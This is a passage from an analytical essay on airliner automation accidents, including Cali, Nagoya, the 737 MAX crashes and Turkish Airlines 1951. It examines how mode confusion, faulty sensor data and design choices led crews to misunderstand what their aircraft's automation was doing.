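- The captain intended to set an angle but had forgotten to change the mode, or had pressed an identical button that switched the altitude display between feet and metres. The investigators considered this "quite probable".
- The captain intended to use vertical speed but dialled 33 from memory, because 3.3 was the number in the briefing. They considered this "quite probable" too.
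- The mode button failed, or the equipment passed on a different number from the one the captain had selected. They considered this "not very probable".

Only the first explanation is a mode error in the strict sense. In the second, the captain knew the mode but carried over a number without its unit. The familiar account, that the crew thought they were setting an angle, is therefore one of two leading explanations and has not been established.

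An equipment fault is hard to rule out. Eight months after the crash, investigators found a control unit on another Air Inter A320 that had corrupted selected values, although it was the only such unit known in 1.4 million flying hours. Corruption of this kind is a less likely explanation because a randomly corrupted value would have matched the briefed number only by coincidence. A failed mode button would not require that coincidence, because the captain would still have dialled 3.3 and seen 33.

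The investigators could not show that the layout had caused the accident, but they concluded that it could have contributed, according to the Aviation Safety Network, an online accident database. During certification, observers had recorded 81 crew errors on 50 test flights and attributed none to confusion over modes, but the records do not show for certain which modes the test crews used. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed with four digits, so that the same selection appears as 3300.

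### Cali, 1995: the letter R

American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, was descending towards Cali, Colombia, on the evening of 20 December 1995, about two hours late. The airport is in a narrow valley between mountains of up to 14,000 feet, and its controllers had no radar. The crew had programmed an approach to runway 01, which meant flying past the airport and turning back. The *Cali Accident Report* (1996), by Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, describes how two short entries in the flight management system contributed to the crash.

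The first entry was a "direct to" command. The controller had cleared the flight to the Cali beacon and asked the crew to report passing Tulua, a beacon on the way. The captain programmed a direct route to Cali, which removed Tulua from the display. On this command, the flight management system drew a straight line from the aircraft to the chosen point and dropped all the waypoints in between, according to the Aviation Safety Network's extract from the official conclusions.

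This would have mattered little under the original plan. But about a minute later, the controller offered the crew a straight-in approach to runway 19, and they accepted after a four-second exchange. The arrival route for runway 19 began at Tulua, so the crew had to find a waypoint that had disappeared from their map while changing charts, reprogramming the approach and descending faster than planned.

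The crew asked whether they could fly directly to Rozo, a beacon near the airport, and the controller agreed. On the chart, Rozo's identifier was the letter R. The crew typed R, and the computer listed waypoints with their coordinates, ordered by distance from the aircraft. The list did not include Rozo, and its first entry was Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá, about 130 miles east-northeast of Cali.

The mismatch came from a rule for building navigation databases. The Colombian government had given both beacons the identifier R, but the database could not hold two entries with the same identifier in one country. Jeppesen, which supplied the data, entered the beacon for the larger city under R and the other under its full name, so a pilot had to type ROZO to find it. Jeppesen's manual explained the naming rules, but the chart still showed Rozo as R.

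The display showed the new route before it was confirmed. When investigators repeated the entry in a simulator, a dashed white line ran from the aircraft off the edge of the map towards Bogotá. Once they confirmed the entry, the line turned solid magenta and the simulated aircraft began to turn. American Airlines required each pilot to get the other's spoken approval before confirming a change of route, but this crew did not do so.

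Flight 965 turned left and flew east for about a minute, still descending. The crew noticed they were off course and turned right, but they did not work out where they were. The captain asked the controller whether they should go to Tulua, which they had already passed, and then fly the Rozo arrival. The controller later told investigators that the request made no sense, but that he did not know enough English to say so.

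About 50 seconds before the recording ended, the captain was still having trouble finding Tulua. The pilots agreed to head for the line extending from the runway, and the captain again proposed going direct to Rozo. They were east of the valley, so this course took them towards a ridge. The ground proximity warning sounded 13 seconds before the recording ended. The crew applied full power and raised the nose, but left the speedbrakes extended. Investigators could not determine whether the aircraft would have cleared the trees if the speedbrakes had been retracted. It hit the mountain at about 8,900 feet, and 159 of the 163 people aboard died.

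The evidence for the entry is much stronger here than in the other two accidents. Investigators recovered a memory card from the flight management computer, and its stored route included R with the coordinates of the Bogotá beacon. The route still led to runway 01, although the crew had spent more than four minutes preparing for runway 19. It also contained the correct entry, Rozo under its full name, but the crew would have had to look for it on a second page, where it was listed as a holding point after the runway 01 approach they no longer planned to fly.

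Aeronautica Civil attributed the accident to the crew's actions, especially their failure to reconsider the new approach when they ran out of time to prepare for it. It listed the disappearing waypoints and inconsistent names as contributing factors. That weighting is reasonable, since the crew could have prevented the accident by checking the map or stopping the descent. But their belief that R meant Rozo was not careless, because it came from the official chart.

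### What determined the meaning of each entry

| Accident | Entry | What the crew wanted | What the system did | What determined the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangalore | 700, probably on the altitude knob | Descend at 700 ft/min | Open descent towards 700 ft | The choice of knob and the altitude capture in progress |
| Strasbourg | 33, probably meant as 3.3 | Descend at 3.3° | Descend at 3,300 ft/min | The HDG-V/S setting |
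| Cali | R | Fly to Rozo | Turn towards Romeo, in Bogotá | The database's naming rule |

In all three cases the system accepted a valid input whose meaning depended on something the crew were not aware of. At Bangalore and Strasbourg this was largely the active mode, the *m* in *E*(*m*, *a*). At Cali, the system flew a direct route, as the crew wanted, but they were mistaken about which place a letter stood for in the stored data. In the notation, sensor readings are the data that can mislead a pilot, but Cali shows that a database can too.

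The missing information was easier to find at Strasbourg than at Cali. The A320 displayed the mode on the annunciator and on the flight control unit, so the Strasbourg crew needed only to look and to connect the label with the number. No label on the Cali crew's screen showed that the database gave Rozo a different name from the chart. That crew could have caught the error only from its effects, such as the coordinates or the line running off the map.

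The effects were also easier to notice in some accidents than in others. The crews at Bangalore and Strasbourg expected a descent and got one, so only the descent rate and the change in speed were wrong. The Cali crew got a turn away from their destination and noticed it within about a minute, but they still crashed. At Bangalore, the check pilot even named the active mode, but neither pilot acted in time on what it meant for the engines.

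Each entry was valid by itself but implausible in context. The altitude was below the runway, the rate of descent was about four times normal for the approach, and the beacon was 130 miles from the airport where the crew were about to land. Sarter and Woods had warned that a system that flagged pilots' inputs would need to infer their intentions. But comparing these three entries with the runway's position and height and the normal approach path would have been enough to flag them.

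## Accidents in which pilots and automation worked against each other

The crews at Bangalore, Strasbourg and Cali did little to resist the automation until late because they thought it was doing what they had asked. In other accidents, the pilots could tell that the nose was too high or too low and pushed or pulled the control column to correct it, while an automatic system trimmed the aircraft in the opposite direction. The system used a more powerful surface than the one the column moves.

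### How an aircraft gets badly out of trim

An airliner's tail has two surfaces that raise or lower the nose. The elevator, a hinged flap, moves when a pilot pushes or pulls the column. It is attached to the horizontal stabiliser, a much larger surface that the pilot or autopilot tilts to trim the aircraft.

The elevator and stabiliser can work against each other if a pilot pushes the control column forward while the autopilot is commanding a climb. On the Airbus A300 and A310 of the early 1990s, a firm push in some modes overrode the autopilot's control of the elevator but left it in control of the stabiliser trim. As the pilot pushed, the autopilot tilted the stabiliser further nose-up, and the pilot then had to push harder to keep the nose down.

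Measured from a trimmed position, the combined effect is roughly

*nose-up effect* = *pS* − *qD*

where *S* is how far the stabiliser has tilted nose-up, *D* is how far the elevator has moved nose-down, and *p* and *q* are the effects of one degree of each. On the A300, the stabiliser with its elevator has about three times the area of the elevator alone, and *p* is considerably larger than *q*. The pilot needs more than one degree of elevator to cancel each degree of stabiliser, and the elevator eventually reaches its limit.

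Until then the aircraft can fly almost normally, which hides the problem. Switching off the autopilot doesn't solve it, because the stabiliser stays where the autopilot left it. Adding thrust makes it worse, because the engines hang below the wings and push the nose up.

### Moscow, 1991

On 11 February 1991, an Interflug A310 was approaching Moscow on autopilot when the controller told the crew to abandon the landing and climb away (a go-around). According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, an account of a later accident, the crew selected go-around mode at about 1,275 feet, and the pilot pushed the column forward to stop the nose from rising so much. The autopilot trimmed against the push until the stabiliser was 12 degrees nose-up and the elevator 14 degrees nose-down.

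At about 1,500 feet, the autopilot changed by itself to altitude-capture mode. The pilot was still pushing, which disconnected the autopilot in this mode but had not in go-around mode. In the notation used earlier, the change in *m* changed *E*(*m*, *a*), the effect of the same action. The aircraft now had high thrust and extreme nose-up trim.

The nose rose to about 88 degrees and the airspeed dropped to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled, dived to about 1,400 feet and then began another steep climb. It went through four of these cycles, reaching 11,755 feet on the last. The crew believed throughout that the autopilot was still on and did not recognise the position of the stabiliser. They recovered after reducing thrust in a dive and then unintentionally operating the electric trim nose-down. All 109 people aboard survived, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Airbus A310-304 D-AOAC,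 Monday 11 February 1991*.

### Nagoya, 1994

On the evening of 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an A300 from Taipei, was approaching Nagoya with the first officer flying by hand and the captain supervising. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructed the last 100 seconds in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996). They began when the first officer accidentally moved the go-around lever, which is just below the knob of the thrust lever. Pilots operate the go-around lever with the same finger movement they use to grip that knob.

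| Seconds | Event | Stabiliser (nose-up) | Elevator (nose-down) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First officer moves the go-around lever at about 1,070 ft | 5.3° | 0–1° |
| 13 | Both autopilots come on, in go-around mode | 5.3° | 3.5° |
| About 31 | Stabiliser nears its limit | 12.3° | 8.5° |
| 44 | First officer switches the autopilots off | 12.3° | Still nose-down |
| 52 | Stall protection adds thrust | 12.3° | 9.9° |
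| 58 | Captain takes over and pushes fully forward | 12.3° | Near its limit |
| 66 | Captain gives up the landing and adds full thrust | 12.3° | Near its limit |
| 86 | Aircraft reaches about 1,730 ft, already stalled | 7.4° | Not steady |
| 100 | Impact | – | – |

The lever increased the thrust and put the flight director into go-around mode, and the aircraft levelled off above the glideslope. The captain noticed at once and told the first officer to "disengage it". One of the pilots then engaged the autopilots, though the Commission could not establish which pilot. It thought the crew may have wanted land mode, which would have taken the aircraft back to the glideslope. The autopilots came on in go-around mode instead, because the flight director was already in it. Pressing the land button did not cancel that mode. The pilots first had to select other modes for both steering and pitch.

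Over the next half minute, the captain told the first officer to push down and twice pointed out that the aircraft was in go-around mode. The first officer pushed and also pressed the electric trim switch three times, but the switch does not work while the autopilot is on. After switching the autopilots off, the first officer reported, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." The aircraft's stall protection then detected a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and increased thrust, which raised the nose further. When the captain later applied full thrust to go around, the nose rose to more than 52 degrees and the aircraft stalled. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people aboard.

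A common explanation for this accident is that the crew believed pushing the column would override the autopilot. The Commission considered this possible, partly because the captain had flown Boeing 747s. The A300 also let pilots use the column to help the autopilot capture the glideslope, which may have led the crew to think they could do so throughout an approach. But the Commission said the captain may instead have given the instructions to push because he did not know that the autopilots were on, or because he thought the first officer had cancelled go-around mode.

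The display showed go-around mode, and the captain named it correctly. Whichever explanation is right, the crew did not know how to leave the mode, so they were at least partly wrong about *T*, the rules for mode changes. The aircraft's manual described the override as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot and warned pilots not to use it against a working one, but it did not explain how to tell whether the autopilot was working. Its instructions for leaving go-around mode were also incomplete.

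The crew had few cues that the stabiliser was moving. Two indicators and two trim wheels showed its position, but they were on the pedestal between the seats, in a dark cockpit. The A300's original design included a sound that warned of stabiliser movement in both manual and automatic flight. British regulators asked Airbus to reduce excessive use of the sound during automatic landings, and Airbus disabled it whenever the autopilot was in command. The sound still warned pilots of trim they commanded with their own switches, but not of automatic trim that could work against them.

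### Three earlier warnings

By the time of the Nagoya accident, Airbus had known about this hazard for nine years. Two similar incidents had occurred before the one at Moscow. In March 1985, the crew of an A300 pushed against an autopilot that was holding 4,200 feet, and the nose eventually rose to 24 degrees before they recovered. In January 1989, a captain approaching Helsinki accidentally triggered the go-around levers, as the first officer later did at Nagoya. The nose rose to more than 35 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots, but the captain recovered by turning the trim wheel by hand.

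After the first incident, Airbus developed a change that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force to the column. The change did not cover go-around mode, in which the next two incidents began. In June 1993, Airbus sent airlines a service bulletin for a modification that extended the function to go-around mode above 400 feet. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that this modification would have disconnected the autopilots at Nagoya and kept the aircraft from getting so far out of trim.

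Airbus had classified the bulletin as "Recommended" rather than "Mandatory". China Airlines therefore decided to modify each flight control computer when it next needed repair, and none needed repair in the ten months before the crash. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission criticised Airbus for acting slowly and explaining the earlier incidents poorly, and the French authorities for not requiring the modification. The authorities made it mandatory in August 1994, and China Airlines finished the work by 7 September, according to the Commission.

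Training had not made up for this gap. After the Moscow incident, the French training centre that Airbus used added an exercise on misusing the autopilot in go-around mode. An instructor marked this exercise complete for the first officer in 1992, but the Commission could not find out what the training involved. The captain trained on a simulator in Thailand with an older checklist that lacked the exercise. French and Taiwanese sources told the Commission that this simulator did not reproduce the override in go-around mode.

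Woods and Sarter found that designers often responded to such accidents by saying that the system had "performed as designed" or by blaming misuse. After the Nagoya accident, the Commission compared the recorded stabiliser movement with a computer simulation and found that the trim had worked as designed. The crew had also done what the manual warned against.

But the design relied on crews not to keep pushing against an engaged autopilot, an assumption the FAA identified. By 1991, three crews had kept pushing. Misuse may be a fair description of what the pilots did in the fourth case, but it doesn't excuse a design that depended on their not doing it.

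### Lion Air 610: trim from an undisclosed function

In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, pilots also struggled against automatic trim, but the autopilot was off. The trim came from the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing added to improve how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack during manual flight with the flaps up. If a sensor on the nose measured too high an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the aircraft's nose down.

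A pilot could interrupt MCAS by trimming nose-up with the switches on the control column. But if the measured angle of attack was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped automatic nose-down trim, but it did not stop MCAS.

The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that the replacement had a 21-degree error that the installation test did not reveal.

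On the next flight, the wrong reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and repeatedly activated MCAS. The crew stopped the unwanted trim by turning off the electric trim with its cutout switches and continued to Jakarta. They reported some of the faults, but not the stick shaker or their use of the switches.

The following morning, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with the same fault. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted from the runway and continued for most of the flight. The two pilots' displays disagreed about speed and altitude. When the crew retracted the flaps, automatic trim pushed the nose down for about ten seconds. They extended the flaps again but later retracted them. KNKT's timeline lists 21 activations of MCAS over the next five minutes or so, and the captain countered them with enough nose-up trim to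 hold altitude.

Meanwhile, the first officer was searching for and reading the unreliable airspeed checklist while answering the controller, who gave the flight eight heading changes. The captain then handed over the controls without mentioning the need to keep trimming. The trim was at 5.4 units (a lower number means more nose-down).

| MCAS trims nose-down | First officer trims nose-up | Lowest trim recorded |
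|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 |
| 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 seconds | 2.9 |
| 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 |

The first officer pulled back with up to 103 pounds (about 47 kilograms) of force but could not stop the descent. MCAS activated once more just before the recording ended. All 189 people aboard died.

The Lion Air crew's mental model was missing a whole rule. Neither their manuals nor their training mentioned MCAS, and the annunciator did not show when it was active. This was not mode confusion in the usual sense, because the pilots had no MCAS mode to misread. The display also did not show that the data MCAS used, the *s* in the notation, were wrong. At Nagoya, the crew could see the name of the mode and had a manual that described it, though badly.

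An alert called AOA DISAGREE should have told them that the two sensors differed. Boeing's certified design included it on every 737 MAX, but a software error meant that it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing discovered the error after the aircraft entered service, decided that it was not a safety problem, and planned to correct it in the next software update for the displays. (Omissions from the documents were not new: pilots' manuals for an older 737 had left out which radio altimeter the autothrottle used, which contributed to a crash in 2009.)

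### Boeing's reasoning

Boeing left MCAS out of the manuals partly because it expected the function to operate only far outside normal flight, so most pilots would never encounter it. It also expected crews to treat a mistaken activation as a runaway stabiliser, a known fault in which the trim moves when it shouldn't. Pilots already had a checklist for that fault, which ended with using the cutout switches. Boeing reasoned that they could recognise and stop the unwanted movement without knowing its cause.

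The same expectation shaped the safety assessment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Boeing did not consider MCAS malfunctions serious enough to require its more rigorous analysis, and assumed that a crew would respond correctly within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* attributes the three-second figure to FAA guidance. Because Boeing rated the malfunctions as less serious, it did not use a simulator to test repeated activations or the full 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement that MCAS could command at low speed.

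The flight before the accident gives Boeing's reasoning some support, because that crew faced the same faulty sensor, knew nothing about MCAS, and still found the right switches. KNKT also identified serious weaknesses in how the accident crew worked. The first officer did not perform the first steps of the airspeed checklist from memory and took a long time to find the checklist, and the two pilots communicated poorly. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that the investigators listed nine contributing factors, several of which had to combine for the crash to happen.

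But the argument depended on the crew recognising a runaway stabiliser, and MCAS did not behave like a typical one. The trim stopped when the pilot used the switches and resumed a few seconds later, so the captain could reasonably think that trimming was working. The faulty sensor also set off several other warnings. The US National Transportation Safety Board later objected that Boeing's simulator tests had not included these warnings, so they had not shown how a crew would respond to all of them together.

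KNKT concluded that Boeing's assumptions about the crew's response had been incorrect. The previous crew's success showed that pilots could find the solution, but not that they would find it reliably and almost immediately, as the safety assessment required. Boeing's design therefore relied on a mistaken picture of the pilots, who had an incomplete picture of the aircraft.

### Ethiopian 302 and the redesign

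In early November 2018, Boeing and the FAA warned 737 MAX crews that a faulty angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim, and referred them to the runaway stabiliser procedure. Neither warning named MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines a few days later. Crews who flew the aircraft that winter had some information about MCAS but had not practised handling the fault in a simulator.

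On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, and its left angle-of-attack sensor soon began to read far too high. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down. The crew turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, as the guidance directed, but the stabiliser was already well out of position. The engines were still near take-off thrust and the aircraft was accelerating, which increased the air load on the tail, and the crew could not correct the trim by hand. The electric trim later came back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people aboard.

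Boeing's warning had included a note that pilots could use electric trim to reduce the forces before switching it off, but this was not a step in the procedure. The crew had been told more than the Lion Air pilots, but they still had to work out the order and urgency of the steps with the stick shaker active and the aircraft close to the ground. US and French investigators accepted that MCAS had played a central part in the crash but thought the Ethiopian investigation had paid too little attention to how the crew managed speed and thrust.

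Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days. The FAA allowed it to return to service in November 2020 with three main changes to MCAS:

- MCAS now compares both sensors and does not activate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more.
- It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, instead of repeatedly.
- It cannot trim so far that the pilots are unable to counter it by pulling on the column.

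Boeing also corrected the missing alert and added MCAS to the manuals, and the FAA required simulator training for pilots. Separate reforms dealt with how regulators certify such systems.

The first change addresses the faulty data. With two sensors, the computer can detect a disagreement but cannot always tell which reading is right, so it turns the function off. Like the A300 modification, which let a firm push disconnect the autopilot, the other two changes give pilots authority over the automation. They let pilots override it with the control they reach for first, even if they haven't worked out what is moving the trim. The A300 modification achieved this only partly. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission warned that on a modified aircraft below 400 feet, a pilot pushing against the autopilot in go-around mode could still drive the stabiliser nose-up.

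## Turkish Airlines 1951: an autothrottle that tried to land

Nine years before the Lion Air crash, a false reading from one sensor helped bring down another Boeing 737. On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 from Istanbul was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in low cloud when the autothrottle pulled the engines back to idle and kept them there. The autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the path to the runway. The aircraft stalled and hit a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway, killing nine of the 135 people aboard, including all three pilots.

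The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010). Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), written for the Board and finished ten months earlier, examines the pilots' side of the accident. The two reports agree on most of the facts and much of the explanation, but differ in how much weight they give to what the crew failed to notice and do.

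The first officer, who was flying, had about 4,000 hours in the air force but was on only his 17th airline flight in a 737. The captain was also his instructor and had almost 11,000 hours on that aircraft. A third pilot, the safety pilot, sat behind them to point out anything they missed.

### From 2,000 feet to the stall warning

The left radio altimeter had been giving wrong heights since shortly after take-off. As the aircraft descended through about 8,000 feet, a horn warned that the landing gear was not down, which made no sense so far from the ground. The captain, whose display showed a height of −8 feet, remarked, "radio altimeter".

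An aircraft normally meets the glideslope from below, in level flight. The controller kept Flight 1951 at 2,000 feet and turned it towards the runway late, so it lined up 5.5 nautical miles out. At that altitude it had to line up at least 6.2 miles out to meet the glideslope from below, so it was about 170 feet too high. To get down to the glideslope, the crew selected vertical speed mode and a descent of 1,400 feet per minute.

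The table counts seconds from that selection, using times from both reports.

| Seconds | Event | Height | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | Aircraft captures the localizer | 2,000 ft | 175 kt |
| 0 | Crew select vertical speed; RETARD appears a second later | 2,000 ft | 168 kt |
| 23 | Safety pilot mentions a radio altimeter failure | – | – |
| 33 | Autopilot captures the glideslope | 1,300 ft | 169 kt |
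| 51 | Captain calls 1,000 feet | 1,000 ft | 160 kt |
| 57 | Crew select landing flaps | 900 ft | 158 kt |
| 70 | Speed falls below the selected 144 knots | 750 ft | 144 kt |
| 85 | Box around the speed turns amber and flashes | – | 126 kt |
| 94 | Stick shaker warns of a stall | 460 ft | About 109 kt |
| 103 | Crew apply full thrust | About 350 ft | – |
| 109 | Recording ends | – | – |

### A false height and an autopilot that had the right one

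In an automatic landing, the autothrottle closes the thrust levers just before touchdown while the autopilot raises the nose. On the 737, this autothrottle mode is called retard flare. According to the Board, the aircraft has to meet all four of the mode's conditions for it to activate.

| Condition | On Flight 1951 |
|---|---|
| Radio height below 27 feet | False reading of −8 feet |
| Flaps beyond 12.5 degrees | Flaps at 15 |
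| Autothrottle in a speed mode | MCP SPD |
| Aircraft not holding or capturing a selected altitude | Met when the crew selected vertical speed |

While the aircraft was holding 2,000 feet, the fourth condition kept the mode from engaging. When the crew selected vertical speed, the aircraft left altitude hold, and the autothrottle closed the thrust levers as it would over a runway. In the notation used earlier, the crew's action *a* was reasonable and the rules *T* worked as designed, but the sensor data *s* were wrong.

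The autothrottle could have used the right altimeter only if the left one had marked its reading as unusable, but the left one sent −8 feet as a normal value. Investigators never found out why. The manufacturer suggested that the radio signal might have passed from the transmitting antenna to the receiving antenna without bouncing off the ground.

The right autopilot took its height from the right altimeter, which was reading correctly, so it continued to follow the glideslope. It did this by adjusting pitch, which left speed to the autothrottle, but the autothrottle does not hold a speed in retard flare mode.

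A wing's lift is

*L* = ½*ρV*²*SC*

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *V* the airspeed, *S* the wing area and *C* the lift coefficient, which grows with the angle of attack until the wing stalls. If the speed drops from 144 to 109 knots and the lift has to stay the same, *C* must rise by a factor of (144/109)², or about 1.75. The autopilot supplied the increase by raising the nose.

### What the crew could have believed about the wiring

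Two of the three pilots had mentioned the radio altimeter, so the crew had some idea which part was faulty. Dekker argues that nothing in their training or manuals would have led them to connect the altimeter with the thrust.

The flight manual described two independent radio altimeters, each supplying the flight control computer on its own side. The computer-based training course taught that the autothrottle moved the thrust levers on commands from a flight control computer. Its diagram showed the left computer in charge, and it had no second diagram showing the right one in charge. A pilot could reasonably conclude that putting the right computer in charge switched everything, including the autothrottle, to the right altimeter.

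| | What the crew could believe | How this aircraft worked |
|---|---|---|
| Height used by the right autopilot | Right altimeter | Right altimeter |
| Height used by the autothrottle | Right altimeter, through the right computer | Left altimeter, whichever autopilot was on |
| Effect of a false left height on this approach | None | Could close the thrust levers |

Training elsewhere could have left the same impression. At another school that Dekker examined, an exam included a question about what happens when the first officer's radio altimeter is not working. The correct answer was that the right-hand autopilot should not be used. One answer counted as wrong was that the autothrottle would not close the thrust levers for landing.

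The Board agreed that the crew could not have known about the link. It said the dependence on the left altimeter came from the original 737's design, which gave priority to the captain's instruments. Some newer 737s had software that compared the two heights and allowed retard flare only if they were within 20 feet of each other. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, had an autothrottle from a different manufacturer and could not use that software. Turkish Airlines flew 737-800s of both kinds. Three weeks after the crash, Boeing told operators that the autothrottle on some 737s "uses left radio altimeter data regardless of the autopilot selected", but pilots who read this still had to find out which kind they were flying.

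It is less certain that this crew reasoned their way to the wrong conclusion. The manuals are good evidence of what the crew could not have known, but only weak evidence of what they were thinking. Dekker suggests that they may have set up the cockpit to isolate the automation from the bad altimeter, and one of his findings treats this belief as fact. But the right autopilot had been on since Turkey, and the airline's normal practice was to use it when the first officer was flying. About 70 seconds before starting down from 2,000 feet, the crew also tried to engage the left autopilot, which would have been odd if they were trying to avoid the left altimeter. (It would not engage, because its computer had stored the −8 feet.) The captain answered the safety pilot's remark about the altimeter with a drawn-out "okay", which is consistent with believing the fault was harmless, but also with being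 busy and not having thought about it.

### One word for two modes

The crew had a clue on the annunciator. When a 737 pilot selects vertical speed, the autothrottle column should show MCP SPD, but on Flight 1951 it showed RETARD.

Pilots also see RETARD at the start of an ordinary level change descent. The display then changes to ARM, a mode in which the autothrottle still protects the aircraft from flying too slowly. The first officer had used level change about five minutes earlier, and RETARD had appeared as it should. In the retard flare mode, the same word means that the autothrottle will hold the levers at idle and pull them back if a pilot pushes them forward and lets go. The autothrottle also stops protecting against low speed, since an aircraft on the runway does not need that protection.

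A pilot could in principle tell the two modes apart. RETARD should not appear with the vertical speed mode, and in a descent it should not stay on once the levers have reached idle. In a normal automatic landing, FLARE would also appear, but the flight director generates that message, and it was using the correct height from the right altimeter.

Dekker doubts that the first officer, on his 17th flight, would remember which autothrottle mode goes with vertical speed. That is a fair point, but it explains less well why the captain said nothing. The captain had probably selected vertical speed himself and was watching the glideslope, and a few seconds later he had to change radio frequencies. Eye-tracking studies have also found that pilots often miss changes on the annunciator.

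The Board says the airline's operations manual required pilots to announce mode changes, while Dekker says they only had to check them. In interviews, some of the airline's 737 pilots said they called out changes and others said they only checked them. A call-out might have prompted one of the three pilots to ask why the mode was not MCP SPD. But the call-out would have been "retard", which fit what they expected because the engines were supposed to be at idle.

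The shared label also hid a difference that mattered when the stick shaker went off. The first officer started pushing the levers forward within a second and got them about halfway. The captain said "I have" and took control, and the first officer apparently let go. The autothrottle then pulled the levers back to idle in about a second. In ARM, the levers would have stayed where the first officer left them. One of the pilots disconnected the autothrottle, but the levers stayed at idle for seven more seconds.

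Simulator tests showed that the crew could have recovered if they had applied full thrust as soon as the warning began. Once the aircraft had stalled, it needed 500 to 800 feet to recover, according to Boeing's flight tests, but it had only 400 to 450.

### Noticing that something has not happened

For the first 70 seconds, the engines idled as the crew wanted. The aircraft had to lose height and speed together, and a 737 needs idle thrust to do that. When the crew selected landing flaps and reduced the target speed from 160 to 144 knots, they had another reason to expect the aircraft to keep slowing.

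At 144 knots, the levers should have moved forward to steady the speed. Instead, the speed kept falling, and the crew had to notice that the levers were still at idle and the annunciator still showed RETARD.

This is much harder than noticing a change. A sound or a moving lever can attract the attention of a pilot who is doing something else. To notice that a lever has not moved, the pilot has to know that it should move, know roughly when, and check at about that time. The crew near Renmark faced a similar difficulty when their aircraft did not return to VNAV, but they had about nine minutes to notice. Here the speed was below its target for only 24 seconds before the stick shaker. (The Board rounds this to 25, and Dekker gives 30.)

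The pilots spent those seconds on the landing checklist. The faulty altimeter had already slowed them down. When they armed the speedbrakes, the disagreement between the two heights made a green light and an amber warning light come on together, and they moved the lever in and out of position three times. Dekker adds that the captain may have been holding the checklist, a large laminated card, in front of the main flight display. When the captain called 500 feet, the speed, shown on the opposite side of that display from the altitude, was about 125 knots. The captain then asked the safety pilot to tell the cabin crew to sit down, which occupied the one person whose job was to catch mistakes.

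The difficulty of noticing an absence explains the early part of the 24 seconds better than the end. In the last 15 seconds, the nose rose from about 5 degrees to 10, and the box around the speed flashed amber for the last nine seconds. The checklist better explains why the crew missed these changes, though the Board acknowledged that it was not clear why nobody noticed the speed during this period.

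### Boeing's advice to watch more closely

Boeing had known since at least 2004 that a false radio height could trigger the retard flare mode. That year its safety review board discussed two approaches on which this had happened, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, the board concluded that there was no safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to step in.

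After the crash, the Board asked Boeing to consider a procedure for radio altimeters that fail in flight. Boeing replied that a checklist has to start from a fault pilots can readily identify, and this failure set off no alert. The right response could also depend on which altimeter was wrong and which version of the 737 they were flying. In Dekker's unkind paraphrase, Boeing instead told pilots to mistrust the machine, "stare harder at it", and intervene earlier.

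There is a good case for Boeing's advice. Pilots who watch their speed do not need to know why it is falling, so the habit also protects them from faults that nobody has foreseen. Boeing could give the advice to every crew at once, without waiting for new software. It had also often worked. *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010) reports that the same aircraft had gone into retard flare unexpectedly on each of the two previous days. Investigators also learned of four similar incidents, in which the crews disconnected the autothrottle and landed safely. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) said that crews had always dealt with similar altimeter problems, except in this accident.

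Dekker replied that people are poor at monitoring machines that almost always work, because long experience gives them no reason to be suspicious. He cited a 2004 report for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, in which people were poor at detecting failures of consistently reliable automation, even after a catastrophic failure, and training made no significant difference. He also objected that the advice did not fix the technical fault, so one bad altimeter could still cut the thrust.

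Dekker's second objection is stronger. The earlier recoveries show that pilots usually catch the problem, but they also helped to hide it, because crews who had dealt with it often filed no report. The accident aircraft had recorded 148 false radio heights over 1,143 flights in the previous ten months, and its pilots had reported only a few. Boeing estimated that its newer 737s had 456 false heights without a failure warning in 2008, but it received only two reports of retard flare that year, so it was judging the risk from a small part of the evidence.

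It is still reasonable to tell pilots to watch their speed, especially while the faulty design is flying, but it is risky to rely on that advice as the main protection. The Board recommended correcting the autothrottle's response to false heights and studying an audible low-speed warning. A warning sound would have given this crew something to notice while they read the checklist.

### The approach at 1,000 feet

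Turkish Airlines required crews landing in cloud to have the approach stabilised by 1,000 feet or go around. Flight 1951 failed on four counts at that height:

- The crew had not yet selected landing flaps.
- The engines were at idle.
- The crew had not completed the landing checklist.
- The speed was slightly above the limit of 159 knots.

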